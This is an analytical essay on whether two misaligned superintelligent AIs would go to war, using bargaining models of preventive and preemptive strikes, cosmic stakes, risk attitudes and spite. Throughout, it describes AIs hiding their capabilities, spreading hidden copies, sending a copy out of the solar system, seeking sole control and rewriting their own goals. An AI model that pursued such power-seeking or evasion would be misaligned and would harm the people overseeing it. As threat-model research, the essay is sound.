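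Limits on chips would not stop either AI from discovering better algorithms for the chips it had. The value of these limits therefore depends on whether progress can keep accelerating on a fixed amount of computing power, a question Davidson considers crucial. If it can't, the laggard would have little to gain from secret research, and the leader could tolerate some doubt about what the laggard was doing in its data centres. But if progress can keep accelerating, even an accurate count of every chip could leave the two AIs with grounds for the kind of suspicion that can lead to war.

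## The advantage of striking first

A preventive strike makes sense only if the attacker expects to be relatively weaker later. But if whoever strikes first fights at an advantage, even two AIs whose relative strength will never change may have a reason to attack. Such an attack is called a preemptive strike. An AI that could disable half of its rival's data centres before the rival reacted would have this reason every day, and its rival might too.

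### Two gunslingers

Fearon illustrates the problem with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, at no risk to himself, but would rather live in peace than fight a duel. Without a sheriff, though, neither can trust the other's promise to leave him alone.

Rivals who expect to deal with each other for a long time can often hold each other to such promises by threatening to answer cheating with cheating. This threat works only if the victim survives to carry it out. A dead gunslinger can't retaliate, so the prospect of a long peace doesn't help the two keep their promises.

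In the bargaining model, let pf be A's probability of winning if A attacks first, ps its probability if B attacks first, and p its probability if both attack at once. There is a first-strike advantage if pf is greater than p and p is greater than ps. Suppose the two sides have agreed that A gets a share x. A surprise attack is worth pf − cA to A, so A keeps the agreement only if x is at least that much. A surprise attack is worth 1 − ps − cB to B, so B keeps the agreement only if x is at most ps + cB. Both conditions can hold only if

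pf − ps ≤ cA + cB

If striking first raises the probability of winning by more than the combined costs of war, no peaceful division holds by itself.

For example, suppose A wins with probability 0.8 if it strikes first, 0.4 if B does, and 0.6 if both attack at once, and war costs each side 0.1. A needs at least 0.7 of the prize to refrain from attacking and B needs at least 0.5, which adds up to more than the whole. If they agree that A gets 0.6 and B gets 0.4, the choices look like this:

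| | B keeps the peace | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the peace | A gets 0.6, B gets 0.4 | A gets 0.3, B gets 0.5 |
| A attacks | A gets 0.7, B gets 0.1 | A gets 0.5, B gets 0.3 |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and each ends up with 0.1 less than under the agreement. For peace to hold, the combined costs of war would have to be at least 0.4, or 0.2 for each side. At that minimum, only the division of 0.6 and 0.4 would be stable.

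Powell sees this commitment problem as another case of shifting power, because a side that holds back gives its rival the chance to strike first. If war destroys a fraction d of the prize instead of a fixed amount, war follows when (pf − ps)(1 − d) > d, which in the example means any d below about 0.29.

### When offence has other advantages

People also use "offensive advantage" to mean that a side loses less by attacking than by defending. Fearon points out that this narrows the bargaining range but does not create a commitment problem. As long as attacking still involves some loss and doesn't change the odds of winning, some division leaves both sides with no reason to attack.

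A third meaning is that weapons make total victory or total defeat more likely and a stalemate less likely. This can make war less attractive to both sides, especially if they care most about survival. Suppose each side values a share x at √x, and so dislikes risk. Before costs, a war that always ended in an even split would be worth about 0.71 to each side, while an even chance of everything or nothing would be worth only 0.5. Decisive weapons would therefore help keep the peace between cautious AIs. For AIs that like risk and value a share at x², the even split would be worth 0.25 and the gamble 0.5, so the same weapons would make war more tempting.

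### Whether fear can feed on itself

In the example with the table, each side wants to attack even a peaceful rival. War is harder to explain if each side prefers peace to a successful surprise attack, but would rather attack than wait for its rival to do so. Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict* (first published in 1960), compares this to meeting an armed burglar in your house at night. You would both prefer that he left quietly. But he may shoot because he thinks you are about to, and you may shoot because you think he thinks so. Small fears might build on each other until one of you shoots.

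Schelling tested this idea with a model in which peace is worth 1 to each side, a simultaneous attack is worth 0, and a successful surprise attack is worth h to the attacker and −h to the victim, where h is less than 1. Each side knows the probability P that the other will attack when it shouldn't, through error or irrationality. Holding back is then worth (1 − P) − Ph, and attacking is worth (1 − P)h, so a rational side attacks only if P is greater than 1 − h. If h is 0.5, neither side attacks deliberately when P is 49%, but both do when it is 51%. Below the threshold, fear of being attacked doesn't increase the original risk of an accident.

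He did find one way for fear to grow step by step between rational opponents. Every warning system misses some real attacks and raises some false alarms, and a more sensitive system misses fewer attacks but raises more false alarms. A side that becomes more afraid will make its system more sensitive, so it becomes more likely to attack by mistake. Its rival then has reason to make its own system more sensitive. Both would be safer with less sensitive systems, but an agreement to use them would be hard to enforce because neither side can see how much evidence the other would require before attacking.

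Powell (1989), in *Crisis Stability in the Nuclear Age*, studied games that are completely stable even though striking first is an advantage. He concluded that this advantage is only one of several factors that together determine whether a crisis is stable. According to Fearon, Powell denied that rational adversaries would be caught in a spiral of mutual fear. Fearon also found it far-fetched that two sides that both wanted peace could fail to arrange it by talking.

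Later work suggests that the answer depends on exactly what the two sides know. Chassang and Padro i Miquel (2008), in *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk*, compare rivals who both know the value of peace with rivals who each have a slightly different private estimate of it. Let V be the value of lasting peace to each side, F the value of a surprise attack, W the value of attacking at the same time as the rival, and S the value of suffering a surprise attack. If both sides know all four values, peace is possible whenever V is at least F. If they are even slightly unsure of V, peace lasts only when

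V − F > W − S

The right-hand side measures how much a side gains by attacking a rival that is about to attack, so the fear of being attacked now matters. If V is 1, F is 0.8, W is 0.4 and S is 0.1, peace is possible with full knowledge but not with slight uncertainty. More accurate private estimates do not remove the problem, because each side must still worry that its rival's estimate is just low enough to make the rival attack.

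*The Hobbesian Trap* (Baliga and Sjöström 2011) shows how a few aggressive opponents can have the same effect. In its model, each side knows its own cost of aggression but not its rival's. A minority have costs so low that they would attack anyone. Those with slightly higher costs attack because they might be facing one of this minority, which gives those with still higher costs a reason to attack, and so on. If even those with the highest costs would attack a rival that was certain to attack them, everyone attacks.

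Talking can almost eliminate this danger if neither side gains much by moving first. In the outcome that Baliga and Sjöström describe, the most peaceful and the most aggressive types both send a friendly message, while those in between send a hostile one. Two friendly messages therefore show that neither side is an in-between type, which breaks the chain of fear and lets the peaceful types risk trusting each other.

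Superintelligences should be better than people at working through such reasoning, but this alone would not prevent war between them. Verifiable disclosure could help if it gave both AIs the same knowledge of what peace was worth to each of them. They would still face Schelling's trade-off between missed attacks and false alarms, and an attack at machine speed would leave little time to check whether an alarm was real.

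The historical evidence for preemptive war is mixed. Baliga and Sjöström cite Germany's plan in 1914 to defeat France within six weeks, before Russia could fully mobilise. Russia's mobilisation set off a German attack on France, despite Russian assurances that it was not aimed at Germany. But Fearon notes that even then, leaders did not think that every possible deal would leave one side wanting to attack. They had been at peace with the same weapons before July. Two new superintelligences would have no such period of peace to reassure them. Fearon thinks first-strike advantages mostly make other causes of war more dangerous by narrowing the bargaining range. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, an essay on Schelling's legacy, criticises Cold War strategists for basing their ideas about surprise attack on a simplistic reading of history.

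### Scattered copies and automatic retaliation

An AI that runs in a few large data centres is vulnerable to a first strike. An attack on its software could spread faster than any human could respond, and destroying a few power stations might shut down most of its chips. A. Nobody, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that AIs would therefore destroy their rivals in a single sudden attack, and that this is the most rational strategy because any AI could betray another. But in Fearon's model, the possibility of betrayal causes war only if the gain from striking first exceeds the combined costs. According to the same post, an attacker might wait until it had found every backup, which could take a very long time if the rival had hidden them well.

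Suppose an attacker has a 99% chance of finding and destroying each hidden copy, independently of the others. It would destroy every copy 37% of the time if there were 100, but only about once in 23,000 attempts if there were 1,000. The weakest assumption here is independence, because identical copies share the same flaws. An attacker with a 10% chance of finding a flaw that disabled every copy would succeed at least 10% of the time, however many copies there were. A copy stored offline would be safer from such an attack, but it could do nothing until something started it on working hardware.

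A surviving copy reduces the advantage of striking first only if it can still use enough chips, factories or weapons to affect the outcome of the war. It could also deter an attack if its retaliation would raise the attacker's cost of war. In the example with the table, a peaceful division would become possible if retaliation raised each side's cost from 0.1 to 0.2.

Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007), in *The Armed Peace*, model a war in which surprise gives an advantage in one battle but not necessarily in the whole war. They cite Japan's 1941 attack on Pearl Harbor, which did not decide the war. Peace depends on whether the victim can credibly threaten to fight long enough to make a surprise attack unprofitable. Such a threat is hard to make credible because after the first battle, both sides would usually rather settle than continue a destructive war. The threat is also less effective when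 the prize is large compared with the cost of each battle.

An AI could try to solve this problem with a system that retaliated automatically, even if no copy of the AI survived to give the order. Such a system would not settle instead of retaliating, but it would deter a rival only if the rival knew about it and believed it worked. It would also bring back the danger of false alarms, since it might mistake a power failure for an attack.

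Schelling suggested making surprise harder for both sides. Two partners who distrust each other can each put a padlock on their shared vault, and if one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him. A leader might benefit from helping the laggard protect its copies, because a laggard that felt safe would have less reason to strike first. Limits on weapons can backfire because, as Schelling pointed out, a country needs enough missiles to have some left to retaliate with after being struck first. Two AIs that agreed to limit their chips might therefore do better to spread the permitted number over many sites than to concentrate them where they were easy to count.

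How much a first strike could achieve also depends on whether superintelligences would be better at attacking computer systems or defending them. An AI that can find flaws in its rival's software can also find and repair its own. The defender can start earlier and knows its own systems better, but it has to repair every serious flaw, while the attacker needs to find only one. Experience with AI-assisted attacks on companies and governments would be a poor guide to this balance, because nobody has seen a contest between an attacker and a defender that could both rewrite all their software within hours. Human organisations often take weeks to repair known flaws, and their attackers usually want money or information rather than to disable everything at once. The Stuxnet worm damaged machinery without disarming its owner, but it is also a poor guide because people designed it for slow, covert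 sabotage.

### What a lead of weeks changes

Suppose again that capability doubles every week and each side's chance of winning is proportional to its capability. If a first strike destroys half of the victim's capability, two equal AIs each win with probability 0.67 if they strike first and 0.33 if they strike second. Peace is possible only if their combined cost of war is at least 0.33. The table shows how this figure changes with the length of the lead, and what happens if a first strike destroys three quarters of the victim's capability instead:

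| Lead | Combined cost needed for peace if a first strike destroys half | Combined cost needed if it destroys three quarters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| 1 week | 0.30 | 0.56 |
| 3 weeks | 0.14 | 0.30 |
| 6 weeks | 0.02 | 0.05 |

A long lead makes preemption less tempting because the leader would probably win and the laggard lose, whoever struck first. Chassang and Padro i Miquel likewise find that unequal strength can reduce the fear that drives preemption. They add that the weaker side must still be able to do enough damage to deter the stronger one, which might otherwise attack because it expected to gain.

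In the table, both AIs are equally vulnerable to surprise, which is unlikely at first. The leader has had weeks to scatter copies and repair its software, while the laggard may still be running entirely in its developer's data centres. Suppose that, with a three-week lead, the leader's first strike would destroy 99% of the laggard's capability and a first strike by the laggard would achieve nothing. The leader's chance of winning is then 0.999 if it strikes first and 0.89 if it doesn't. Peace requires the combined cost of war to be at least 0.11, and if each side's cost were 0.06, the laggard would have to give up about 94% of the prize.

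This advantage could disappear within days as the laggard spread its own copies, so the leader would also have a preventive reason to attack immediately. A laggard that understood this would hide its new abilities until it was safe. The leader might therefore have to act on suspicion alone during the period when an attack was most likely to succeed.

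## The cost of war compared with astronomical stakes

Every cause of war discussed so far has to outweigh the cost of fighting. In most of the examples, that cost was between 5% and 20% of the prize, which is plausible for two states that fight over a province and wreck much of it. Two superintelligences might instead fight on one planet over every galaxy that a spacecraft from Earth could ever reach. The cost could then be a tiny share of the prize.

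### A fixed loss and a growing prize

In Fearon's $100 example, war costs each player $20 and the bargaining range is $40 wide. Suppose the prize grows to $1 million and war still costs each player $20. Going to war with an even chance of winning is then worth $499,980 to each, so the range runs from $499,980 to $500,020. It is still $40 wide, but that is 0.004% of the prize instead of 40%.

Avoiding war still saves the players a total of $40 when the prize rises from $100 to $1 million, but mistakes about the odds matter far more. If a player overestimates its chance of winning by one percentage point, it overvalues war by $1 when the prize is $100, which is small compared with the $40 bargaining range. When the prize is $1 million, the same mistake makes it overvalue war by $10,000, which is 250 times the range.

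A long future has the same effect as a large prize. In Fearon's model of gradual concessions, where a new prize arrives every period and β is the discount factor, a war's fixed cost to the two sides, as a share of all present and future prizes, is

(c1 + c2)(1 − β)

If the combined cost of fighting equals two periods' worth of the prize, it is 2% of the prize's total discounted value when the discount factor β is 0.99 and 0.0002% when β is 0.999999. Powell points out that fighting in effect becomes costless as β approaches 1. Bargaining power then no longer matters, because it determines who gets the savings from peace, and those savings are a tiny share of the prize.

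Powell suggests it may be more natural to assume that war destroys a fraction d of all benefits, present and future. The cost of war as a share of the total then doesn't depend on how patient the sides are. A sudden jump in the odds must therefore reach d/(1 − d) to make patient sides fight, at least if the side making the demands is satisfied with the present division. If the dissatisfied side makes all the demands, a jump of any size is still enough, because that side takes everything peace would save and leaves its opponent no better off than in a war.

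So a war between superintelligences is nearly free only if its losses stay the same size as the prize grows.

### How large the prize is

Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates how much of the universe a civilisation starting from Earth could ever affect. Because the expansion of space is accelerating, even light that leaves Earth today will never reach a galaxy that is now more than 16.5 billion light years away. About 20 billion galaxies lie within that distance, containing between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars. *A Map of the Universe* estimates that radio signals from Earth will eventually pass about 2 × 10²¹ stars, which is near the lower end of that range.

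Much of this region may be useless. Ord puts its total mass and energy at about 10⁵³ kg, but 69% of that is dark energy, the unknown form of energy that drives the acceleration. About 98% of the matter is either dark matter, which nobody knows how to use, or gas spread very thinly between the galaxies. Slow spacecraft would also reduce the prize, because the volume within reach depends on the cube of their speed. At a tenth of the speed of light, they could reach only a thousandth as much matter. Ord's figures also rest on the standard model of cosmology, which may be wrong. But even if all these corrections made the prize a million times smaller, it would still contain at least 10¹⁵ stars.

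An AI would count all this as part of the prize only if it cared about distant resources. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, argues that delaying space settlement loses an enormous amount of value on any view in which additional good things count equally no matter how many already exist or when they happen. Bostrom was discussing human values, but the same conditions apply to an AI's goals.

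The second condition matters greatly. Suppose an AI values each year 1% less than the year before. Light takes about 100,000 years to cross the Milky Way, and over that time discounting would reduce any value to about 10⁻⁴³⁶ of its original size. For this AI, the prize is the solar system and the nearest stars, and a year's delay reduces the prize's value by 1%. An AI that doesn't discount the future would lose almost nothing from the same delay.

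### What each kind of loss amounts to

If the Earth were destroyed, an AI that cares about distant galaxies would lose about 2 × 10⁻²⁸ of the reachable matter. For the same reason, it would give up very little by sparing the Earth. The whole solar system makes up about 6 × 10⁻²³ of the reachable matter by mass, or 3 × 10⁻²¹ if dark matter and thin gas are useless. Measured by starlight, its share is about 10⁻²⁰, using Ord's estimates of the power of the Sun and of all reachable galaxies. The absolute loss stays the same however many galaxies are at stake.

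At the start, every chip, factory and launch site would be on Earth. The winner of a war could rebuild any that were destroyed, so losing them would mainly delay it.

Delaying expansion would also lose little. Ord calculates that the reachable part of the universe shrinks by about one part in 5 billion for each year of waiting. Delay is a proportional cost because it removes the same fraction of the galaxies whether all of them are at stake or only some. If a war delayed expansion by a year, d would be 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. If the winner needed a century to rebuild, d would be 2 × 10⁻⁸.

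These losses are enormous in absolute terms. A one-year delay would lose about three galaxies. Bostrom estimated that each second of delay in settling just our local supercluster of galaxies loses the potential for about 10²⁹ human lives, if computers could simulate them. Two AIs that avoided a year's delay would have three extra galaxies to share, so their bargaining range would be three galaxies wide. With 20 billion galaxies to divide, they could very easily fail to find a division within that range.

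The calculation changes if a war might ruin both sides. Let q be the chance that neither AI can ever leave the solar system afterwards. If A would otherwise win with probability p, war is worth p(1 − q) to A and (1 − p)(1 − q) to B. For risk-neutral AIs, this has the same effect as a war that destroys a fraction q of the prize. A 5% chance of mutual ruin therefore creates a bargaining range about a billion galaxies wide.

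| What war would cost | Type of cost | Share of the prize |
|---|---|---|
| The Earth | Fixed | 2 × 10⁻²⁸ |
| The solar system | Fixed | 10⁻²⁰ at most |
| One year's delay | Proportional | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| A million years' delay | Proportional | 0.0002 |
| A 5% chance that both sides are ruined | Proportional | 0.05 |

The expected loss from the 5% chance of ruin is 250 million times the loss from a year's delay, and at least 5 × 10¹⁸ times the loss of the solar system. Bostrom made a similar comparison for humanity, arguing that reducing the risk of permanent catastrophe by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. At Ord's rate of loss, the same reduction would be worth a delay of about 50 million years.

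Nobody knows the real chance of mutual ruin, and 5% is only an illustration. The expected loss is this large only if ruin is permanent. If one hidden copy of either AI survived and took a million years to rebuild, it could still reach 99.98% of the prize. Scattered copies make a first strike less tempting, but they also reduce the expected loss from war by making mutual ruin less likely. An AI could lower the chance of ruin further by sending a copy of itself out of the solar system before the fighting began. On the other hand, superintelligences might invent far more destructive weapons, and an AI might build a system that would ruin both sides to deter an attack.

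### If the war continues into space

A war that began on Earth could continue in space. If both sides had already launched spacecraft, they could fight over each new star system, and the losses would grow with the territory. Ord estimates that the expansion of the universe will take about 150 billion years to isolate our group of galaxies from its neighbours. Until then, a war in one place could spread to others.

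The AIs might also waste resources in a race without ever attacking each other. *Space races* (Sandberg, 2018) finds that if two groups of the same species race for the universe and each can see what the other is doing, the group with more resources completely pre-empts the other. If so, an AI that held 51% of the solar system might get nearly all of the distant galaxies, and a small concession near the halfway point could decide which AI gets them. The AIs would therefore need an agreement about distant galaxies as well as about the resources near Earth.

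It is hard to say how much such a race would waste. Raising a spacecraft's speed from 99% to 99.9% of the speed of light takes about 3.5 times as much energy and adds less than 3% to the volume it could eventually reach. This suggests extra speed soon stops being worth the energy. But ignoring the expansion of space, the faster craft would reach a galaxy a billion light years away about nine million years earlier, and that lead might decide who got the galaxy.

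In a standard economic model of contests, each side's share of a prize equals its share of the total spending on it. Two equal rivals then each spend a quarter of what the prize is worth, so together they waste half of it. Early in the race, the AIs couldn't waste that much, because all the resources in the solar system are negligible compared with the galaxies at stake. They could later, if each already held many galaxies and was competing for a similar number. The cost of a conflict in space might therefore be anywhere from almost nothing to about half of the prize.

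The prospect of a destructive conflict in space may sometimes favour war on Earth, because peace could leave the AIs guarding their galaxies against each other for billions of years, even if they never fought. If a quick war on Earth caused only a year's delay, then by Powell's argument about the burden of arming, the war would be worthwhile if it avoided a permanent defence burden of more than one part in 5 billion.

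### How cheap war strengthens the other causes

When war would destroy almost none of what is at stake, a very small shift in power is enough to cause a preventive strike. By Powell's condition, a patient side attacks if its chance of winning is about to fall by more than d/(1 − d), where d is the expected share of the stakes lost to war. Suppose two AIs are equally capable, each one's chance of winning is proportional to its capability, and one stops growing while the other doubles every week. If war carries a 5% chance of mutual ruin, the stalled AI has reason to attack if it expects to stay stalled for about two days. If war causes only a year's delay, less than a thousandth of a second is enough, and no agreement to limit growth could keep two AIs that evenly matched.

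If war cost a few billionths of the prize, peace would hold only when striking first barely raised a side's chance of winning. Helping a rival protect its data centres might reduce that advantage from 40 percentage points to one, but one point would still be far too much.

Uncertainty about strength is also more likely to cause war when the cost of fighting is small compared with the stakes. In the earlier example, A knew only that its chance of winning was between 0.3 and 0.7, and its best demand led to war half the time when the combined cost was 0.2. If the only cost is a 5% chance of mutual ruin, war follows about 87% of the time. If the only cost is a year's delay, the two sides avoid war about once in 2 billion cases, because A loses so little by fighting that it makes a demand only the weakest possible B would accept.

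When A is uncertain about B's cost of war, a larger prize need not change the chance of war. If A's cost is 0.1 of the prize and B's secret cost is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.2, the chance of war is 25%. It stays at 25% even if the prize grows until these costs are a billion times smaller as a share of it. A then asks for only a minute amount more than B would certainly accept, but B's cost has shrunk in the same proportion, so B is as likely as before to refuse.

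This holds only if both sides' costs shrink together. If A cared about distant galaxies and B discounted the future heavily, the same damage could be trivial to A but serious to B, and the chance of war would then rise from 25% towards 50%. Fearon proved more generally that, for many forms of uncertainty A might have about B's cost, some risk of war remains once A's own cost is small enough.

The small loss from delay does help the AIs in one way, since it lets them negotiate slowly. Ord observes that a year's delay would be worthwhile if it raised the chance of a successful launch by one part in 5 billion. At that rate, two AIs could spend a thousand years building inspection systems and lose only 0.00002% of the prize. But they would have to keep their relative power almost constant in the meantime, or one of them would do better to attack than to keep negotiating.

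### Attitudes to risk

All these results assume that the AIs value a guaranteed half of the prize as much as an even chance of winning it all. Most people would prefer the guaranteed half. Fearon notes that if both sides share this preference, there are deals they both prefer to war even when war costs nothing.

Suppose each side values a share x at √x. With even odds, a costless war is worth 0.5 × √1 = 0.5 to each side. A certain share of 0.25 is worth the same, since √0.25 = 0.5. Both sides therefore prefer any split between 25% and 75% to war, so the bargaining range covers half the prize even though war is costless.

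Much weaker caution also creates a substantial range. The table shows the range for a costless war at even odds:

| How much a side values a share x | Smallest share it prefers to war | Width of the bargaining range |
|---|---|---|
| √x | just over 0.25 | 0.50 |
| x to the power 0.9 | just over 0.46 | 0.07 |
| x to the power 0.99 | just over 0.497 | 0.007 |
| x | just over 0.5 | None |
| x² | just over 0.71 | None |

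In the third row, the sides are so nearly neutral that their ordinary decisions would hardly show the difference. Even so, the range is about 35 million times as wide as the one a year's delay creates. Between two slightly cautious AIs, the danger of losing everything would do far more to prevent war than the damage from the fighting.

Uneven odds narrow the bargaining range, because a side that is almost sure to win faces little risk. If both sides value a share x at √x, and one side wins with probability p, the range has width 2p(1 − p). A leader with a three-week lead and a 0.89 chance of winning would accept any share above 0.79, and the laggard would accept any share above 0.012, so the range is about 0.2 wide.

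Caution also weakens a side in bargaining. If the odds are even and only B is cautious, B will accept as little as a quarter of the prize, while A insists on at least half. B therefore has a reason to pretend it doesn't mind risk. If A believes B, it will ask for less, but if A suspects a bluff, the two may fight even though both would have preferred a settlement.

For AIs that like risk, war would have to be very destructive before a peaceful split suited both. Suppose each values a share x of the prize at x² and the odds of winning are even. If war was certain to destroy part of the prize, it would have to destroy at least 29% of it. If war instead carried only a chance of mutual ruin, that chance would have to be at least 50%, because a risk of losing everything deters these AIs less than a certain loss of the same average size. Powell replies that even such opponents would prefer a lottery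 with the same odds as the war and none of the destruction. But the loser would then have to hand over the prize without fighting, and nobody could force it to.

### Which attitude a misaligned AI would have

An AI's attitude to risk depends largely on what it would do with more resources. An AI that wanted as many copies of something as possible, and valued each copy equally, would be risk-neutral. Twice as many galaxies would hold twice as many copies, so it would value half the galaxies for certain as much as a 50% chance of all of them. The cost of war matters most for such an AI, and a low cost is most dangerous.

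An AI that could fully achieve its goal would be much more cautious. If one galaxy were enough for everything it wanted, going to war would risk that galaxy for almost no gain. Two such AIs could agree on almost any division of the 20 billion galaxies.

Human preferences offer some support for both possibilities. Bostrom observes that extra wealth does little for people today once they have met their basic needs. But he adds that advanced technology might turn resources into much longer lives and greater mental powers, and these might not become less valuable as people got more of them. An AI that valued its own thinking might likewise never have enough computing power.

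Many AIs could have a mixture of limited and unlimited goals. Suppose an AI has a limited goal worth 1, which a single galaxy would satisfy, and an unlimited goal worth g times the share it holds. If g is greater than 1, the odds are even and war costs nothing, war is worth (1 + g)/2 and a peaceful share x is worth 1 + gx. The AI therefore prefers peace whenever x is greater than

1/2 − 1/(2g)

Between two AIs of this kind, the bargaining range has width 1/g, where g is how many times more the unlimited goal matters than the limited one. If it mattered ten times as much, the range would run from 45% to 55%. Even at a thousand times, the range would be 0.1% of the prize, or 20 million galaxies. A minor goal that is easy to satisfy can therefore widen the bargaining range more than the destruction of the solar system would, provided that losing the war would mean losing that goal too.

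Training could give an AI goals it can fully satisfy, or it could teach the AI to gamble. A system that gets the maximum reward for completing a task, and no extra reward for going further, might learn goals it can satisfy. If training rewards only the best of many attempts, it favours strategies that occasionally do extremely well, even if they usually fail. An AI that learned to gamble this way might do the same in a war. Reckless rulers tend to lose their states, but a newly trained superintelligence might never have faced a gamble that could destroy it.

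## Indivisible stakes, hostile goals and divided agents

In the bargaining model, two AIs can split the prize in any proportion, but supreme control over the world may be indivisible. If only one AI can hold it, no compromise exists, and an AI that wants it has to win it by force.

In *The Polarity Problem*, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue that the first strategic, power-seeking AI would benefit from disabling every other agent that could obstruct its plans. In their model, this AI ends up as the only one if it can prepare an attack in less time than its lead plus the time its rival needs to prepare a defence. If the lead is 15 days and a defence takes three, for example, the rival is ready after 18 days, so both survive if an attack takes 30 days to prepare. The argument explains why each AI would like sole control, but not why the two couldn't share control. Each side in Fearon's model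 would also most like to have the whole prize, but both still prefer some divisions of it to war.

### When the prize must go to one side

Suppose the prize really is indivisible. A will give it up without a fight only if p, A's chance of winning, is no greater than its cost of war, cA. B will give it up only if 1 − p is no greater than cB. War therefore follows when

cA < p < 1 − cB

If war costs each side 0.1 of the prize, this covers every value of p between 0.1 and 0.9.

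As Fearon pointed out, though, the side that takes the prize can usually compensate the other with something else. With even odds and costs of 0.1, B would let A have the prize in return for anything worth more than 0.4 of it. A leader with a three-week lead and a 0.89 chance of winning would have to give the laggard only about 0.01 of the prize's value. An indivisible prize is therefore most dangerous when the two sides are evenly matched. States have often made such payments. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and in 1898 President McKinley looked into buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it, but the two countries went to war anyway.

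Opponents can also link several disputes and trade concessions across them, take turns, or draw lots. Mafia bosses apparently avoided wars by using lotteries to allocate construction contracts among families. But some of these solutions are unthinkable in practice. The Franco-Prussian War arose from a dispute over which prince would become king of Spain. Fearon remarks that doubtless nobody thought of having the candidates alternate, which would have violated too many conventions to be workable at home. He concludes that when a dispute seems indivisible, the cause is usually domestic politics rather than the thing in dispute. Two misaligned AIs have no public to answer to, so they should find it easier to accept an unconventional settlement.

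### A lottery with the same odds as war

The lottery that Powell described for opponents who like risk also works for a prize that the two sides can't divide or pay each other to give up. If A's chance of winning the draw is p, the same as its chance of winning a war, the draw is worth p to A and 1 − p to B. A war that destroyed a fraction d of the prize would be worth p(1 − d) to A and (1 − p)(1 − d) to B, so drawing lots instead gains A pd and B (1 − p)d. With even odds and d at 0.2, each side expects 0.5 from the draw and 0.4 from war.

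The same argument applies to any costly way of settling the dispute, provided both sides agree on how likely each outcome is. Powell compares the draw to binding arbitration, which both parties to a lawsuit should prefer to an expensive trial if their chances of winning are about the same in either. But arbitration doesn't work if the loser can still go to court. If A loses the draw, it can accept nothing or fight for an expected payoff of p − cA, so it fights whenever p is greater than cA. B fights after losing whenever 1 − p is greater than cB. An unenforced draw is therefore safe only if each side would rather surrender the prize than fight for it. Powell concludes that indivisibility is a commitment problem, which leaves two rational explanations for war instead of Fearon's three.

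*When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022) makes the same point with two countries that draw lots for a holy site. A Mafia family that loses one contract presumably accepts the result because it hopes to win the next, but a draw for supreme control would happen only once. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 language models and found that the newest Google models cooperated throughout repeated games but always defected once nobody could punish them. The loser of a draw for supreme control might reason the same way unless the AIs had bound it beforehand to accept the result, perhaps by building a successor together.

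### What two AIs would actually dispute

Most of the prize is easy to divide. Two AIs sharing 20 billion galaxies can draw a border almost anywhere. Data centres are also easy to divide, since each AI can keep those it already holds.

In the first weeks, though, a few important assets may be one of a kind. Suppose a single security system decides which software may run on most of the world's chips. An AI that can change the system's rules can lock its rival out, so half the authority over it is worth less than half as much as full authority. The AIs could agree that every change needs the approval of both. This shared veto would give neither AI the full benefits of control, but if each has an even chance of winning a war and would bear costs of 0.1, each would prefer the veto to war as long as it provided more than 0.4 of those benefits. They could also dismantle the system. Either solution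 works only if neither AI can secretly bypass the veto or build a replacement.

Compensating an AI for going without such an asset may be harder than sharing it. The asset's value lies mainly in what its owner could take later, perhaps every galaxy within reach. The owner could promise half of them as compensation, but the other AI might no longer have the power to collect them when they were due. Immediate compensation would avoid this problem, but nothing on Earth is worth half the galaxies to an AI that cares about them.

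A prize can also be indivisible because of what an AI wants. Suppose one AI wants a certain kind of object to exist nowhere in the universe, and the other wants to make as many of them as possible. If the first AI cares only about complete success, controlling half the galaxies is worth nothing to it.

### Spite, unforgivingness and love of risk

Clifton and colleagues use the term "conflict-prone preferences" for goals that reduce the range of outcomes an agent prefers to conflict. An all-or-nothing goal can be seen as an extreme love of risk. Suppose the odds are even and each AI values a share x at xⁿ. Both will then accept an even split only if the chance that war ruins them both is at least 1 − 2¹⁻ⁿ. This threshold is 50% when n is 2, as found earlier, and 99.8% when n is 10.

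An unforgiving AI would rather punish its opponent forever than accept anything less than its preferred settlement. Two such AIs with different preferred settlements will fight no matter how destructive the war would be.

Spite is a preference for frustrating what others want. One simple way to model it is to suppose that an AI subtracts s times its rival's payoff from its own. An AI with s at 0.5 would give up one unit to cost its rival anything more than two. If both AIs are equally spiteful, working through the two war conditions again gives a bargaining range of width

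(cA + cB)(1 − s)/(1 + s)

If only one is spiteful, the width is (cA + cB)/(1 + s). With costs of 0.1 each, the range shrinks as follows:

| Weight on the rival's loss (s) | Width if one AI is spiteful | Width if both are |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 0.10 | None |
| 4 | 0.04 | None |

Clifton and colleagues consider it "prima facie quite unlikely" that conflict would cost an AI nothing, because this happens only at the extremes of a spectrum. The formulas for spite support this view. One spiteful AI eliminates the bargaining range only if it cares about nothing except harming its rival, and two eliminate it only if each minds its rival's gains at least as much as it values its own.

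Milder spite is still dangerous because it strengthens other causes of war. When s is 0.5 for both AIs, they bargain as if war cost a third as much. In the earlier example of secret strength, where A knew only that its chance of winning was between 0.3 and 0.7, this raises the probability of war from 50% to 83%.

### How training could produce hostile goals

Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, suggest several ways in which training might favour spite. The simplest is to select whichever AI scores highest against its opponents. Suppose an action lowers an AI's score by one point and its only opponent's by three. The AI gains two points relative to its opponent, so selection favours the action. The effect should be weaker with many competitors, since an AI that lowers its own score to harm one of them helps all the rest.

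Spite can also help an AI get a better deal, because opponents will offer more to avoid a fight. With even odds and costs of 0.1, an ordinary AI accepts any share above 0.4. An AI with s at 1 insists on more than 0.5, so an opponent that knows this has to offer more. Training among AIs that can recognise each other's goals might therefore reward spite even if the AIs seldom carried out their threats. A superintelligence might also choose such a goal for itself. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) argues that an AI might rewrite its own goals to become better at bargaining, promising and threatening, provided that others could at least partly observe those goals.

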